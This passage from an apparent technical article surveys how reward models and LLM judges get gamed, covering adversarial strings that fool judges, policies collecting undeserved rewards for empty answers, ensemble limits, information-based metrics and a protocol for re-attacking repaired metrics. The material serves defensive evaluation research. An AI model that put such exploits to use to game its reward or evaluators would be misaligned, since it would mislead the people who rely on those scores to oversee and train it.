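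Their experiments on another judge, Omni-Judge, are more informative because they used the same attacks on every version. The researchers retrained it on strings found using models from its own family, Llama, then tested it on strings found using other families. The table shows how often at least one string fooled each version.

| Training examples | Strings from the same family | Strings from other families | Correct answers accepted |
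|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | At least 98.5% |
| 265 strings, sampled without regard to kind | 0.0% | 32.3% | 100% |
| The same 265, with nine kinds weighted equally | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
| The ten most successful strings | 1.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Five strings of different kinds | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

All four repairs look excellent in the first column of results, but the simplest did not help against unfamiliar strings, and training on the ten most successful strings made the judge far easier to fool. The reason seems to be a lack of variety in the training pool. Two kinds of string made up 87% of it, leaving very few examples of the others. The last version resisted almost every attack, but it also rejected a sixth of the correct answers, which would make it a poor judge. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

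Li and colleagues also tested a repaired version of a larger judge, Qwen3-30B, by training a small model to solve maths problems with the judge providing the reward. Five of ten runs with the original judge ended with the model collecting large numbers of undeserved rewards, mostly for empty answers, but no run with the repaired judge did. This is better evidence than the table, because the small model had to find the exploits itself. It had only half a billion parameters, though, so a stronger model might find exploits that it missed.

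### Combining reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should reduce the gain from exploiting each mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The example below uses five invented reward models and a multiple of 0.5.

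| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Exploit of one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.20 |
| Exploit of all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The mean lets through an exploit that badly fools one model. The other two methods stop it, but none of the three stops an exploit that fools every model.

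Coste and colleagues ran a gold-model experiment with five small reward models and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which held back real improvement.

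Results on human preference data were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the unoptimised output 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble from five different pretraining runs.

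But the ensemble's members still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers ended up formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Training against individual members had the same effects, so averaging them couldn't help.

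*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported a similar outcome after training a model to solve school maths problems, using several language models as evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same happened with one evaluator.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

A formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

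J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and 100 are worth 1.98. No number of judges would be worth more than two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion about training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained model approaches the one that is best according to the biased average.

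Disagreement between judges can't reveal a shared error. If five judges all overrate an answer by 10 points, their scores look exactly like those of five perfect judges rating an answer that is 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions.

Human ratings can reveal errors that the judges share, but noise in the ratings looks like shared error too. Suppose the judges' shared error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise in a single human rating has a standard deviation of 16. Measured against that rating, the shared error would appear to have a variance of 10² + 16² = 356, or a standard deviation of almost 19. This can be corrected by having two people rate each output, computing the judges' errors relative to each person, and taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. The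 covariance excludes the raters' noise and gives the true variance of 100. This works only if the raters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges', so it won't reveal an exploit that also fools people.

In practice, an ensemble should combine metrics of different types, as Jon and Bojar did when they summed BLEU and COMET.

### Scoring shared information

Some metrics are harder to game by design. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, study metrics that estimate mutual information, which measures how much one text reveals about another. If X is the text under evaluation and Y is the reference, then for any rewriting σ that adds no information about the task,

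I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The data-processing inequality implies that padding an answer or making it sound more confident can't increase the information it carries about the reference, so an ideal information metric would never give a higher score for either change.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of two texts exactly. The best estimate in the study uses a language model to judge whether the answer supports each separate statement in the reference. The score is the share of statements supported, minus the same share for an unrelated reference. If an answer supports three of four statements from its own reference and none of four from the unrelated one, it scores 3/4 − 0/4, or 0.75. Adding vague filler that seems to support one more statement in each reference would leave the score at 4/4 − 1/4, or 0.75.

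The formal guarantee allows for estimation error. Let ε be the largest gap between the average estimated score and the true mutual information, over the original texts and every allowed manipulation of them. A manipulation can then raise the average score by at most 2ε, because it can't increase the true mutual information, and the estimate can be at most ε too low before the manipulation and ε too high after it.

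The weak point is the assumption that ε is small. It requires the language model to stay accurate even on texts altered to fool it, which is most of what one would want to prove. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is strong and rely on experiments.

They tested the metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In some tests they removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence, which should lower a good metric's score. In others they tried to raise the score by rephrasing the text, adding filler or exaggerating its claims. The first column shows the range of correlations with human ratings across four datasets.

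| Metric | Correlation with people | Lost information missed (of 37 tests) | Manipulation rewarded (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, by statement | 0.20–0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Information, whole text | 0.04–0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30–0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.26–0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.21–0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The statement-level metric did best on both kinds of test, but the judges agreed more closely with people. The design seems to matter more than the underlying model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded 20 of the 30 manipulations as an ordinary judge and none as part of the information metric.

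Passing all 30 manipulation tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a metric passed if its average score did not rise significantly, which is easy for a noisy or insensitive metric. The whole-text version also passed all 30, yet it missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. The score increases that counted as failures for the judges may also be partly deserved, since a rephrased answer can be easier to read. Most importantly, the manipulations were fixed in advance, and the paper recommends testing with an adversary that searches for new ones.

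Another problem in translation is that an ideal information metric would score an untranslated copy of the source at least as high as any translation made without seeing the reference. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because such a translation can't contain more information about the reference than the source does. The metric would therefore need a separate language check, like the one Liu and colleagues added to MetricX.

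### Separate checks for each item

Another option is to write checks for each item, as the Last Translation Benchmark does with its verification rules. For "Il treno parte alle nove", the checks might be that the output is in English, mentions a train, says it leaves, gives the time as nine, and adds nothing. "The train leaves at five" passes four of the five, so if the score is the share of checks passed, it gets 80%, and an optimiser could still choose it for its style. If the score requires every check to pass, the translation gets zero.

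Strict rules also reject good outputs. If each of five checks wrongly fails a correct translation 2% of the time, independently, about 10% of correct translations will fail at least one. An output with a single error can still pass if just one check misses the error.

There is little direct evidence on how well item-specific checks withstand optimisation, and what exists is mixed. LMUnit is a model that grades answers using unit tests written in ordinary language. When Li and colleagues attacked it with strings found using a much smaller judge, the share of bad answers that scored at least 4 out of 5 rose from 38% to 81%, though the test used only 100 examples. Still, splitting a judgement into small questions evidently doesn't help much if the model that answers them is easy to fool. The questions can also be incomplete, as when Mahmoud and colleagues' models gained points on a rubric while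 their answers got worse.

### The repeat-attack test

A test of any of these repairs compares the original metric with the repaired one:

1. Score the old exploits with the repaired metric. If they still beat good outputs, the repair has failed.
2. Choose new inputs and run the original search against both versions, with the same generator, limits on outputs and number of scores.
3. Run a different kind of search against both versions, again with equal budgets. If the first search was best-of-n, the second could use a language-model editor or train a generator.
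4. Mix the results and have people rate them blind, using a rule for confirming exploits that was written in advance. Compare the share of inputs with a confirmed exploit.
5. Compare how well the two versions agree with people on ordinary outputs, and check that the repaired one hasn't started to reject good ones.

The second search has to attack the original metric as well as the repaired one. Otherwise a researcher who finds new exploits can't tell whether the repair made the metric worse or the new search is stronger. Both metrics also need the same number of attempts, since more attempts turn up more exploits in any metric.

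It also helps to keep some kinds of exploit out of the retraining data and test the repaired metric on them. Training on half of the wrong-number exploits and testing on the other half can show only that the metric has learned to catch wrong numbers.

### An example in which a new exploit succeeds

Suppose a translation metric's scores barely change when a number is wrong. Researchers retrain it on translations with wrong numbers, and its scores for translations of "Il treno parte alle nove" change as follows.

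| Translation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The train leaves at nine" | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| "The train departs at five" | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| "The train leaves at nine from platform four" | 0.83 | 0.84 |

After the repair, the translation with the invented platform scores highest, instead of the one with the wrong time. It already outscored the correct translation before the repair, but the search returned only the top result, which had the wrong time.

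The researchers then run the full test on 200 new sentences. Each search gets 256 scores per sentence.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Old exploits that still beat a correct translation | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Confirmed exploits from best-of-256 | 60 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
| Confirmed exploits from a language-model editor | 50 of 200 | 56 of 200 |
| Ordinary pairs on which the metric agrees with people | 700 of 1,000 | 690 of 1,000 |

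The repair only partly worked, although the first row alone makes the metric look fixed. The second row shows a real improvement against best-of-n, because this generator often gets numbers wrong but seldom invents details. The editor can add a platform to almost any sentence about a train, so it succeeds about as often as before, and the increase from 50 to 56 is well within chance.

The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose the repair changed the metric's choice on 80 of the 1,000 pairs, losing agreement on 45 and gaining it on 35. The net loss is 1 percentage point with a standard error of about 0.9, so there may be no real loss, or one of almost 3 points. A larger sample of ordinary pairs would narrow this range.

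On these results, the repaired metric is better for selecting among this generator's samples, but there is no evidence that it is safer to train against. The next repair should add examples with invented details and keep the ones with wrong numbers, so that the first weakness doesn't return. Even if both searches then found nothing in 200 sentences, exploits could exist for up to about 1.5% of sentences (at 95% confidence), and a long training run might find them.
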